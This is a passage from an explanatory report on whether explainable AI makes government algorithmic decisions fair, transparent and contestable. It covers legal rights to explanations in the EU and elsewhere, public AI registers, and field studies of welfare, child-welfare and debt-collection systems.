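Suppose a model catches 80 percent of fraud in each of two groups, and a quarter of the people it flags in each group have committed fraud. If 2 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second commit fraud, the model wrongly flags 4.9 percent of honest people in the first group and 10 percent in the second. When fraud rates differ, an agency using an imperfect model cannot equalise the share of fraud caught, the share of flags that are correct and the share of honest people flagged, so somebody has to decide which inequality matters most. The fraud rates in past records may also reflect whom the agency chose to investigate.

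Public opinion does not settle the matter either. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), 85 people judged unequal results partly by whether they thought the groups really differed, rather than simply demanding equal error rates.

An audit finds an unequal outcome but not its cause, which an explanation of the model can help identify. In the postcode example, the agency could use SHAP to find that postcodes account for most of the gap, then retrain the model without them. It would have to repeat the audit, because rent or distance to work might act as a proxy for postcode and reproduce the gap. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's designers knew of this danger when they left gender and ethnicity out of the 15 inputs to their readable welfare model, but the model was still biased.

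## Do explanations make government decisions transparent to the people they affect?

An explanation makes a decision transparent to the person affected if she learns from it why the agency made the decision and can check the reason. Governments also use the word "transparency" for disclosures that may help an auditor or a journalist but not the person affected, as when Rotterdam gave reporters its welfare model.

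### Four kinds of disclosure

Suppose the agency refuses the kitchen hand's claim. The fraud model gave it 70 points, so an official opened the file, compared it with her tax record and wrongly concluded that she had hidden earnings. The agency could disclose four different things:

| Disclosure | What she might read | Use in an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | "We use software to help select claims for checks" | She can ask whether it scored her claim |
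| The code or data | The four scoring rules as a computer program | Little for her, though an expert could attack the rules |
| How the system works | "A change of income raises the score, especially with a new address. Officials check scores above 50" | She can object that moving house shouldn't count, but this doesn't show that the refusal was wrong |
| The reasons for her refusal | "Tax records show earnings of A$13,000 this year, and you reported none while on benefit" | She can send payslips showing that she earned the money before she claimed |

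Only the last directly supports an appeal, and it differs from an explanation of her score. A letter with SHAP figures would explain why the model flagged her, but the official refused the claim because of the earnings. Hidden earnings, unlike a score of 70, are a ground for refusing a benefit. If her appeal disputed only the 35 points for her change of income, it would not address the official's reason for refusing the claim.

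An agency can be right that someone broke the rules and still have picked that person's file because of nationality. To contest the selection rather than the finding, the person would need to know how the model scores people in general and how often it flags each group. The students investigated by DUO lacked this information for years.

### The duty to give reasons

Public bodies had to give reasons long before they used AI. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must tell welfare recipients its reasons and give them a hearing before it stops their payments. Dutch law also requires agencies to base their decisions on sound reasons and to state those reasons.

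In 2017 the Dutch Council of State applied this duty to software. When granting permits, the authorities relied on a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm or road would add to protected nature areas. The judges held that the authorities had to publish all the choices, data and assumptions behind the program without waiting for a request, because objectors could not otherwise check the results.

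French law is more specific. When an agency uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone, that person can ask how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, which weights it applied to the case, and what operations it performed. The kitchen hand could find out how the algorithm calculated her 70 points and what role the score played in the refusal. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control.

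### When a computer decides alone

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, adds rights for people whose cases a computer decides without human involvement. If such decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, Article 22 allows them only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, part of the law's introduction, so lawyers argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed. The EU Court of Justice settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) by recognising one.

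In that case, a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good, so the explanation she received contradicted the decision.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should give CK its formula, her value on each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a short, clear account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, and the agency could not use the system's complexity as an excuse. The judges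 suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result.

That suggestion comes close to a counterfactual explanation. But the judges also required that the person be able to understand which of her data the company used. The imaginary bank's letter, which mentioned a woman's income but left out her sex, would fail that test even though everything in it was true.

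The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. Enforcing it is harder, because CK did not win a right to see other people's scores. If a company believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake. A benefits agency that rents its model therefore can't refuse every request by citing its supplier's trade secrets.

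The GDPR guarantees human review and a chance to contest the result when an automated decision rests on a contract or consent. Public bodies usually rely on a law instead. That law must contain its own "suitable measures" to protect the people affected, so their protection depends partly on what their parliament wrote.

These rights are also limited to decisions "based solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that officials nearly always follow might count, but the kitchen hand has no way of knowing how often officials overrule the score.

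### A model the state would not show

The Dutch government kept the model behind its SyRI system secret. SyRI combined records on matters such as work, tax, housing, debts and benefits, and reported people with a raised risk of fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered this secrecy and held that the law behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the law did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and intruding on people's lives.

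The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But the state had not published SyRI's risk model or indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour. The law did not require it to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. The state gave the court too little information to check its claims, including its assurance that SyRI used no self-learning methods. The judges also could not rule out discrimination, which was a real risk because the authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

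The judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated, and they did not decide whether its reports were automated decisions under the GDPR. XAI software would not have helped them, because nobody outside the government had access to the model. The state reasonably worried that disclosure would help people evade detection, but that was a weak argument for withholding the model from the judges, who could have examined it in confidence.

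### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act covers many of the cases that the GDPR may miss. Its right to an explanation (European Commission, *Article 86*) applies when an agency takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if an official signs the letter. High-risk systems include those that authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. A person who believes that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The kitchen hand should therefore learn that the score led the official to open her file and that the refusal was based on her earnings.

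An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR. This argument is fair for fully automated decisions, since Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. It is less convincing for government, where much of the AI supports decisions made by people.

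The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias and override a result. The Commission's *Article 26* text requires agencies to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and to tell claimants that they are subject to such a system. These rules make control, which some reviews of XAI left out, a legal requirement. But officials who can override a wrong flag may still approve it, as many participants did in the experiments on reliance.

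Most of these rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before the requirements for high-risk systems were due to start, postponed them. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, including meaningful information about automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
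| AI Act, right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, human oversight and agencies' duties (Articles 14 and 26), for benefits systems | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Claimants may not be able to rely on Article 86 until December 2027, even though the article itself has not been delayed. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* delays only three sections of the Act, but these include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. If a claimant invoked Article 86 today, an agency could argue that no system legally has that status yet, and it is unclear whether a court would agree.

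The Act may also delay explanations of decisions made with older systems. It applies to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date. On one reading, an agency that introduced a fraud model in November 2027 would owe claimants no explanation under the Act for more than two and a half years. It would still have to give reasons for its decisions under ordinary administrative law.

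### Public registers

A register discloses the least of the four things, since an entry mainly shows that a system exists. Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, main users, status, developer, capabilities, data sources and expected results.

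| Recorded in the register | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for government employees to use | 86.3% | 353 |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% | 88 |
| Data practices not specified | 24.4% | 100 |
| Still in development | 44% | 180 |
| In production | 39% | 160 |
| Developed in-house | 43.3% | 177 |
| Developed by an outside vendor | 38.1% | 156 |

Das and colleagues found much less information about the people who work with these systems. Entries rarely describe how staff learn to interpret the output or what they do when it looks wrong, and many mention no risk of error. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used in processing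 visa and permit applications, is not listed under that name.

The team concludes that the register offers "visibility without contestability". The team's evidence supports this as a description of the entries, but it does not show that officers are badly trained or that nobody reviews the flags. The 86 percent figure is also limited, because it classifies systems by who uses them rather than whom they affect. A border officer's screening tool counts as internal, even though a wrong flag affects the traveller.

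The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has a better form than Canada's, with fields for several of the things missing in Canada: how a tool fits into a decision, how staff review the output, what training they need and how a member of the public can appeal. The government launched the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. In late November 2024, however, the public collection held only nine records, covering far fewer systems than Canada's first release. Departments have published more since then.

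The EU will have its own database, and the AI Act forbids public authorities from using high-risk systems that are missing from it. Under the 2026 amendments, a supplier who decides that a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is not high-risk must still register it, but no longer has to summarize the reasons for that decision. Regulators can ask for the full assessment, but the public has to trust the supplier's decision.

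None of these registers would show the kitchen hand whether a system had scored her claim. An agency could fix that cheaply by printing the system's register entry number on every letter about a decision that involved the system.

### Justifying a decision or revealing the mechanism

Since code and register entries help claimants so little, an agency might prefer to justify its decisions and leave the mechanism to specialists. Some also argue that revealing the mechanism can make decisions seem less legitimate. People who see how an agency makes decisions may find compromise and guesswork where they expected careful weighing. Code they cannot read may make them feel less in control, and some will suspect that the agency has published a false version. Few officials are programmers, so they need to ask basic questions when planning a system, but if they plan it in public they may not ask for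 fear of looking foolish.

A justification avoids most of these problems. It is short and identifies who is responsible, and giving one treats the claimant as someone who deserves a reason. She only has to object when a reason looks wrong, not monitor the agency. Officials who know they will have to justify a decision may also take more care over it. The experiments that compared explanation with access to the algorithm give this view some support.

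A justification can conceal the real cause of a decision, because an official can decide for one reason and write down another that sounds better. Defenders of justifications reply that people's behavior in private differs less from their behavior in public than one might think. In a 2007 study of lobbyists in the European Union, the political scientist Daniel Naurin found that they had to offer serious, well-reasoned arguments even behind closed doors.

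That reply is weaker for AI. A lobbyist has to persuade somebody, so bad reasons are a handicap even in private, whereas a model can add points for nationality without anyone having to defend it. The official who writes the letter may not know that it did. DUO justified its system clearly, by assuring people that origin played no role, yet the system discriminated. Public acceptance doesn't show whether a justification is accurate, since even empty explanations can raise trust.

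The two kinds of openness can be given to different people. The claimant gets a reason she can answer, and an independent body learns how the system works and checks that the reason is true. The Court of Justice set up a similar arrangement for trade secrets, but it applies only when someone like CK complains. Most people whose letters contain a plausible but false reason will never complain.

A regulator could check routinely instead. It could draw 50 letters at random, compare the stated reasons with the officials' notes, and resubmit each claim to the model with the supposedly decisive fact changed. If 5 percent of all letters gave a false reason, the chance of at least one appearing in the sample would be

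1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

so the regulator would probably have a false letter in front of it, along with the records needed to recognise it.

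## What happened when public bodies used explained systems?

In the few cases that researchers and journalists have documented well, success seems to have depended more on a system's purpose and how managers ran the office than on explanations. Some agencies also explained much less to their staff than the model made possible.

Field studies can show how officials use these systems under working conditions and stakes that experiments leave out. An official has other files waiting, may have had little training on the software, and may have managers who count how often staff overrule it. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or a family without rent money, while people who misjudged used cars in an experiment risked very little.

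Field studies provide weak evidence about cause and effect. An agency that introduces explanations often changes its software and procedures at the same time, and it rarely keeps an office working the old way for comparison. Agencies also choose whether to admit researchers, so the offices studied may be better run than most.

### A readable model that staff could not read

Allegheny County has used its readable scoring tool for child welfare since 2016. When a teacher or relative phones the hotline to report abuse or neglect, a call screener collects records on the family and runs the tool. It returns either a score for the risk that the child will later go into care or a message that the county must investigate. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. To drop a case that scores 18 or more out of 20, the supervisor has to override the tool and write down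 why.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. The county's tool had been in use for about five years, but most of these workers knew very little about it, and one asked the interviewer how it worked. The county had published documentation on the web but deliberately told its own staff little, for fear that they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

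So the staff made their own explanations. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool. Some ran it twice, once with a relative left out, and compared the results, which amounts to a homemade counterfactual. Their conclusions were partly right:

| What some or most staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
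| The more people in a report, the higher the score | True for parents and alleged abusers, but more children lowered the score |
| The type of allegation makes little difference | It had counted since 2018 |

Staff used these beliefs to judge when a score was too high. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, and a screener who recognised this would discount a score that the reports seemed to have raised. In another case, staff overrode a high score that seemed to come from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also investigated a family with a low score because the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting and whom the score did not account for.

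Secrecy did not fully stop staff from adjusting their entries either. One worker who thought allegations affected the score was wary of entering too many if that would raise it unfairly.

Some staff also followed scores they did not believe. An analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings, and workers suspected an unspoken limit on them. One supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Workers who sent comments about scores they doubted sometimes got a reply explaining why the score was right, and some stopped commenting. The caseworkers who investigated cases never saw the score, so supervisors found it hard to explain why they had sent a weak case for investigation.

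One screener wanted to see the top three factors behind each score, and several workers wanted a way to test changes to a case. Either feature would probably have corrected the mistake about children and shown more quickly when a score rested on a custody dispute. But neither would have removed the pressure to agree or changed what the tool predicted, which was harm over two years, while screeners mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now.

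The researchers watched staff use the tool in only 21 decisions, and they could not establish whether the overrides were right. They did find that screeners had information about the families that the model lacked, which may explain the earlier statistical result that screeners overruled many faulty scores.

### Combining a tool with judgement

Snow's *From satisficing to artificing*, completed in 2020, draws on interviews with 13 people in children's services in the United States and the United Kingdom about three tools. Snow invented the word "artificing" for combining a tool's output with one's own judgement. Nine people were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool but did not always follow it. Five said it had no effect on their decisions, and one seemed to defer to it. Two people fitted two of these descriptions.

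Snow also gave them invented cases. In one, a tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance, but a week earlier colleagues had wrongly dismissed a nearly identical case of abuse. Several people said the earlier case would make them more cautious. Snow counts such reactions as bias, and found some bias in seven of the nine people who combined the tool with their own judgement. Calling this caution bias seems a little harsh, since a recent mistake in a similar case is a reason to check more carefully.

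The people who combined the two generally knew which data the tool used and what it predicted, while those who ignored it often did not. Some thought the tools could not use case notes, although both AI tools did. Better explanations might not win over the people who ignored the tool. People with the same tool and training differed greatly in how well they understood it, so those who already valued it may have taken more trouble to learn about it. Some also liked their tool because it usually agreed with them, which makes selective adherence likely.

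Staff also seemed more willing to use a tool when they could get its mistakes fixed. One of the British tools, a dashboard that raised flags by fixed rules, often had out-of-date data. One user visited a school about a child the dashboard had flagged as high risk and learned that the child had died. She felt that her complaints had no effect, and she ignored the tool. Another user knew the data were out of date, but she had joined a pilot to improve them and kept using the dashboard.

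The other British tool gave staff a two-page brief with a summary of the risks, a chronology and suggested help. At one site, neither of the two people Snow interviewed was using it, because nobody required them to. Five of the 13 interviewees were talking about a tool they did not yet use in their work, so their answers describe what they expected to do.

Danish job-placement caseworkers had another use for a machine's advice, persuading other people. Denmark's employment agency had introduced a model that predicts which newly unemployed people are likely to stay unemployed. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, 2021) held a workshop with about 35 caseworkers, then interviewed others and watched meetings at a job centre. Caseworkers struggled to understand the model's predictions and did not see what they were for.

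Caseworkers were much keener on advice they could show to somebody else. Managers have to approve the cost of a medical report, and an algorithm's recommendation could strengthen the caseworker's request. A jobseeker might also accept an internship more readily on hearing that it had helped most people in the same position. An explanation used this way does not help the caseworker find a mistake, and the jobseeker cannot check it.

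At the workshop, caseworkers voted on whether an algorithm could help decide when to request medical records. Nine would have let it decide, 14 would have let it advise, and nobody rejected it. In later interviews, however, caseworkers explained that the timing matters because a jobseeker may take such a request as a sign of distrust. An agency that had relied on the vote might have automated a step that needs tact.

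### Amsterdam's interpretable model

Amsterdam tried from the start to avoid opacity in Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications go to investigators. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city used a generalised additive model called an explainable boosting machine and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. In the Dutch register of government algorithms, the city said the algorithm made it "transparent and explainable" which data had led to a flag.

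Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year. It also consulted a council that included welfare recipients, whose criticism led the city to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. The council argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on applicants was disproportionate, an objection that making the model readable does not address.

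The city tested for bias by counting wrong flags in each group. It chose to compare wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group, so that no group would carry more of the burden. Lighthouse Reports also calculated other measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
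| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that officials had judged about 60 percent of the non-Dutch cases and 47 percent of the Dutch ones worth investigating. The measures conflict when the rates differ this much, and the officials' judgements may also have been biased. When the city tested its caseworkers, it found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

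The team then reweighted the training data so that serious errors by applicants with a non-Western nationality counted for less and similar errors by Western applicants counted for more. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on incoming applications, and its flags led to real investigations. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. In late November the city dropped the project. It had found the model biased and no better than its caseworkers, and political pressure was growing, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

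Being able to read the model did not prevent these problems, and the city discovered the bias by counting outcomes. Investigations probably rose because the threshold for flagging people was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The model's curves show how the number of past addresses changes a score, but they cannot show who will apply for welfare in the future.

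The city's openness was more valuable. The city gave journalists the model and ran the tests they designed, so outsiders could check much of its account. They still had to trust the city's totals, because privacy law barred them from seeing individual records, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own results.

### Five hazards in Rotterdam

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model was opaque, so explanations had more to offer there. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology used a method from safety engineering to assess how much. They mapped who could influence which welfare recipients were selected for investigation and listed the ways that control could fail. For each failure, they asked whether the best imaginable explanation would have helped.

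| Hazard | Could explanations reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Poor or biased data | No, because officials have to decide which inputs are legitimate |
| Officials cannot interpret or correct the model's output | Yes, partly |
| Recipients do not learn that a model selected them | No, because the city has to decide to tell them |
| Complaints come late or not at all | Yes, partly, by showing people what they could dispute or change |
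| The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have cleared | No, though staff could check how often someone has been investigated |

Explanations could therefore reduce two of the five hazards, and neither of them completely. When the researchers considered counterfactuals for the Rotterdam model, one method produced explanations that changed up to 70 facts about a person, which nobody could act on. Charts of how inputs work together would not have gone far either, because 315 inputs make

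315 × 314 / 2 = 49,455

pairs to inspect.

XAI can address two of the five hazards, a larger share than Buszydlik and colleagues' phrase "small fraction" suggests. The count also does not show how much harm each hazard causes. If most of the harm came from officials who could not interpret the scores, explanations might help a lot. The hazards are also hypothetical. The researchers chose them from public documents, and the city turned down their request for an interview. However, Amsterdam's experience supports the first row of the table, because a readable model with only 15 inputs still depended on doubtful data.

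### A debt system that people accepted

Revenue NSW, which collects fines and taxes in the Australian state of New South Wales, can take unpaid debts directly from people's bank accounts. After it automated the process, orders to banks rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. Some debtors were homeless or otherwise unable to pay, and complaints rose sharply. The state's Ombudsman later found that full automation, with no human judgement, was unlawful.

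In 2018 the department introduced a model to find people who should be spared. It compares debtors with people already known to be vulnerable, using more than 20 facts such as age, debt and type of offence. A likely match stops the automatic order, and a caseworker then contacts the person and can offer an alternative to payment, such as drug rehabilitation. Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026), in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*, report that complaints fell by 87 percent and that the Ombudsman ended his investigation. They credit six approaches:

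| Approach | What the department did |
|---|---|
| A purpose that benefits customers | Used AI to protect vulnerable debtors |
| Radical honesty | Told the Ombudsman, unions and legal-aid lawyers about problems, and asked what it had missed |
| Diverse expertise | Had data scientists listen to calls alongside experienced caseworkers |
| Rigorous development and monitoring | Chose traceable decision trees over neural networks, and tested each new version against the current one |
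| Human discretion | Let caseworkers overrule the model |
| Support from law and oversight | Took legal advice, commissioned audits and asked for limits on its own powers |

XAI appears only in the fourth row, as the choice of decision trees. An interviewee defended that choice by saying the department had to be able to explain how it reached a decision. This probably helped to reassure regulators and senior officials, but it is unlikely to explain much of the fall in complaints, because people whose bank accounts are no longer emptied have less to complain about, whatever kind of model is responsible. A mistaken match also costs the debtor nothing, so few people have a reason to demand an explanation.

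The comparison with Robodebt supports the same conclusion. Smith and colleagues write that the two schemes differed in purpose, consultation, system design and legality, but they do not list readability as a difference. If anything, Robodebt was the easier of the two to follow.

Even the model's effect is uncertain, because the department had introduced a protected minimum bank balance in 2016 and added human review in 2019, and either could have reduced complaints. The researchers did not measure public trust directly, and many of their interviewees had helped to build or run the system. The model's reported accuracy of 96 percent is impressive only if the test included a much larger share of vulnerable people than the department had found among its customers. It had identified about 46,000 vulnerable people among more than 3 million customers, and at that rate a model that labelled nobody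 vulnerable would be about 98.5 percent accurate.

One interviewee said that honesty about the model's problems lowered trust at first among the people the department consulted, but raised it later. The initial drop matches the British experiment in which reading about AI's drawbacks reduced trust in government. That experiment measured trust only once, so it could not have detected a recovery.

### Where field studies and experiments disagree

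Participants in experiments are given an explanation, but in Allegheny County and Rotterdam the people who needed one never got it, because the agency had decided not to provide it or had not thought to. In *Elucidating a 'black-box' transcends explaining the algorithm*, Rajiv interviewed 16 people at two Dutch national agencies and found that many AI systems were built but never adopted, partly because of obstacles that explanations may not be able to remove.

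In experiments, people often follow wrong advice, but the child-welfare workers more often questioned or ignored it. The most likely reason is that they had information the AI lacked. Kawakami and colleagues point out that in much of the research the AI has everything the human knows and sometimes more, whereas a screener has spoken to the caller. An official who has talked to the kitchen hand about when she lost her job is in a similar position, but one who has only her file is closer to the people in the experiments and may be just as easy to mislead.

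Researchers also tend to treat following advice as a sign of trust. In Allegheny County, some staff followed scores they distrusted because they expected to be questioned if they didn't. If overrides fell after the county added explanations, its records would not show whether the explanations had persuaded staff or staff had grown more worried about the monthly meetings.

The survey experiments found that explaining a decision raises citizens' trust modestly. In New South Wales, complaints fell steeply after the department began to treat vulnerable people better. The two results are compatible because the experiments changed only the explanation, while the department changed the decision itself. An agency that reads only the experiments could easily spend its money on better letters when its debtors mainly need it to stop emptying their accounts.

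## Why do critics say explainable AI has not met its goals, and what do its defenders answer?

Most critics of XAI accept that engineers can produce explanations, but object that these explanations have not made government AI more trusted or easier to hold to account. Defenders reply that explanations already help the people who build AI systems, and would help officials and citizens too if designers involved them.

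### Seven obstacles

The criticism aimed most directly at government comes from de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022), in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*. Janssen also led the visa experiment in which people did best with readable rules, so this is not an attack from outside the field. The paper lists seven challenges, which the kitchen hand's claim can illustrate:

| Challenge | What it could mean for the kitchen hand |
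|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | She cannot judge whether a score of 70 is fair |
| Contested explanations | One analyst names her income as the main reason for the flag, another her address |
| Changing data and decisions | The agency retrains the model, and the reasons in last month's letter no longer apply |
| Interacting algorithms | Other agencies' software produced some of the data, so nobody can trace the whole chain |
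| Dependence on context | A new address adds 30 points to her score and none to that of a neighbour with a steady income |
| Wicked problems | People disagree about how many honest claimants an agency may wrongly flag |
| Stated causes the model may not use | The letter blames a fact that played no part in the score |

The evidence for some of these challenges is strong. Laypeople often misread explanations, and different methods often give conflicting ones. Other challenges depend on the agency's choices. It can keep a model fixed between updates and record which version scored each claim, so that an old letter still describes its decision accurately. The last challenge is the familiar one of faithfulness, or whether an explanation matches the system in use. De Bruijn and colleagues think only regular audits can establish this, but resubmitting a claim would be enough to check a narrow statement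 about it.

The paper overstates its argument about wicked problems, which are problems where people dispute both the facts and what would count as a good solution. It concludes that nobody can explain something so ambiguous, but judges explain their rulings in cases where reasonable people disagree. An agency can likewise explain why its model flagged a claim without proving that its fraud policy is right, and someone who understands the explanation but still objects is objecting to the policy.

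### Political conflict and impact

De Bruijn and colleagues also sort decisions by how much political conflict surrounds them and how much they affect people:

| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| Little conflict | Few people want an explanation, and simple rules may be enough | People accept most decisions, but someone who loses may complain and make the issue political |
| Much conflict | People suspect even small decisions, which may come to seem important | People distrust the explanation, however good it is |

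They expect explanations to cause conflict in the bottom right corner because people there have strong reasons to look for faults and, given the seven challenges, will always find some. An opponent of fraud profiling can say that the letter oversimplifies, that another analyst would have named a different cause, or that the model has changed since.

The paper's three cases give this argument little support. They are SyRI, the American reoffending scores, and a British system that helped decide which visa applications needed more scrutiny. De Bruijn and colleagues chose them to illustrate failures to explain AI-based decisions, so they cannot show how often explanations fail. The cases also include no measure of trust before or after an explanation.

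In two of the cases, people seem to have had no explanation to reject, because the Dutch state kept SyRI's model secret and the maker of COMPAS did the same with its formula. People who protest against a secret system may be asking for an explanation.

The grid is also hard to prove wrong. All three cases are in the bottom right corner, but the paper allows that they may have started elsewhere and moved there because of their effects. If a quiet decision can be reclassified as contested after an explanation fails, no result could count against the theory. In a fair test, researchers would place each decision on the grid before anyone read an explanation of it.

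The limited direct evidence is mixed. The Dutch survey experiment on explaining algorithms used two serious and politically charged scenarios, a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explanations raised trust, but the effects did not hold in both scenarios, and the participants had no visa or benefit to lose.

The 2020 exam grades in England fit the theory better. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* reports that almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected. The government then explained which aims had shaped the algorithm, such as limiting grade inflation, and people could see how those aims had hurt good students at large state schools. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant both resigned.

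De Bruijn and colleagues judge XAI largely by whether society comes to accept the decisions. That conflict counts as a failure by their standard, but as a success if the aim is warranted trust.

### Seven strategies and the evidence for them

The paper proposes seven strategies that could replace or supplement XAI, but acknowledges that nobody has tested them in practice. Research done for other purposes provides evidence relevant to most of them.

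One strategy is to explain the decision instead of the AI. A judge, for example, would have to give reasons for a sentence beyond the risk score. De Bruijn and colleagues note that American judges have to justify departing from the score but not following it. Supervisors in Allegheny County face a similar imbalance with the highest scores. Requiring reasons either way would remove one incentive to follow the score, and research on automation bias suggests that people rely on machines less blindly when they have to answer to others. Officials might still write stock phrases or hide their real reasons.

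Another approach is to let professionals challenge the algorithm, by having both judge the same cases and studying where they disagree. This approach probably has the best support. Amsterdam compared its model with its caseworkers, found the model no better and dropped it. Screeners in Allegheny County overruled many faulty scores. But in pooled experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, so somebody has to check afterwards whether the professional or the algorithm was right.

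The paper also recommends negotiating an algorithm's design with the public. This is worth less if the public cannot reject the algorithm. Amsterdam's welfare council won some changes by negotiating, but the city went ahead when the council asked it to stop.

"Value-sensitive" design means leaving out facts such as race and gender, then testing whether they affect the results anyway. The evidence supports testing much more than it supports leaving these facts out. Neither DUO nor Amsterdam used ethnicity as an input, yet both had biased systems.

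Agencies could also explain how an algorithm was built and publish its risks and instructions for use, much like the leaflet in a box of medicine. Allegheny County has been unusually open about its tool, publishing its methods and commissioning outside evaluations and an ethics study. Pamuk notes that experts still disagree about whether the tool is racially biased, and that no public forum has resolved the question for the families involved.

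Another strategy is to build institutions, such as regulators and review committees, that can oppose the people who design and use algorithms. How well these institutions work depends on what they can find out. The Ombudsman in New South Wales found that fully automatic debt collection was unlawful, but the Australian Ombudsman cleared Robodebt after an official misled the office.

The remaining strategy is to run competing algorithms and send a case to a human when they disagree. Suppose two models each misjudge 10 percent of claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong about 1 percent of claims, and only 1.2 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share of claims that both get wrong is

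0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

If two programs each get 10 percent of yes-or-no cases wrong and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5 percent of cases, and about 6 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong. De Bruijn and colleagues ask for independently collected data to avoid such shared errors, but a benefits agency usually has one tax record for each claimant. In Salganik and colleagues' test on American families, the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. Under Robodebt, a second program that averaged the same yearly income would have agreed with the first.

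### Whose goals explanations serve

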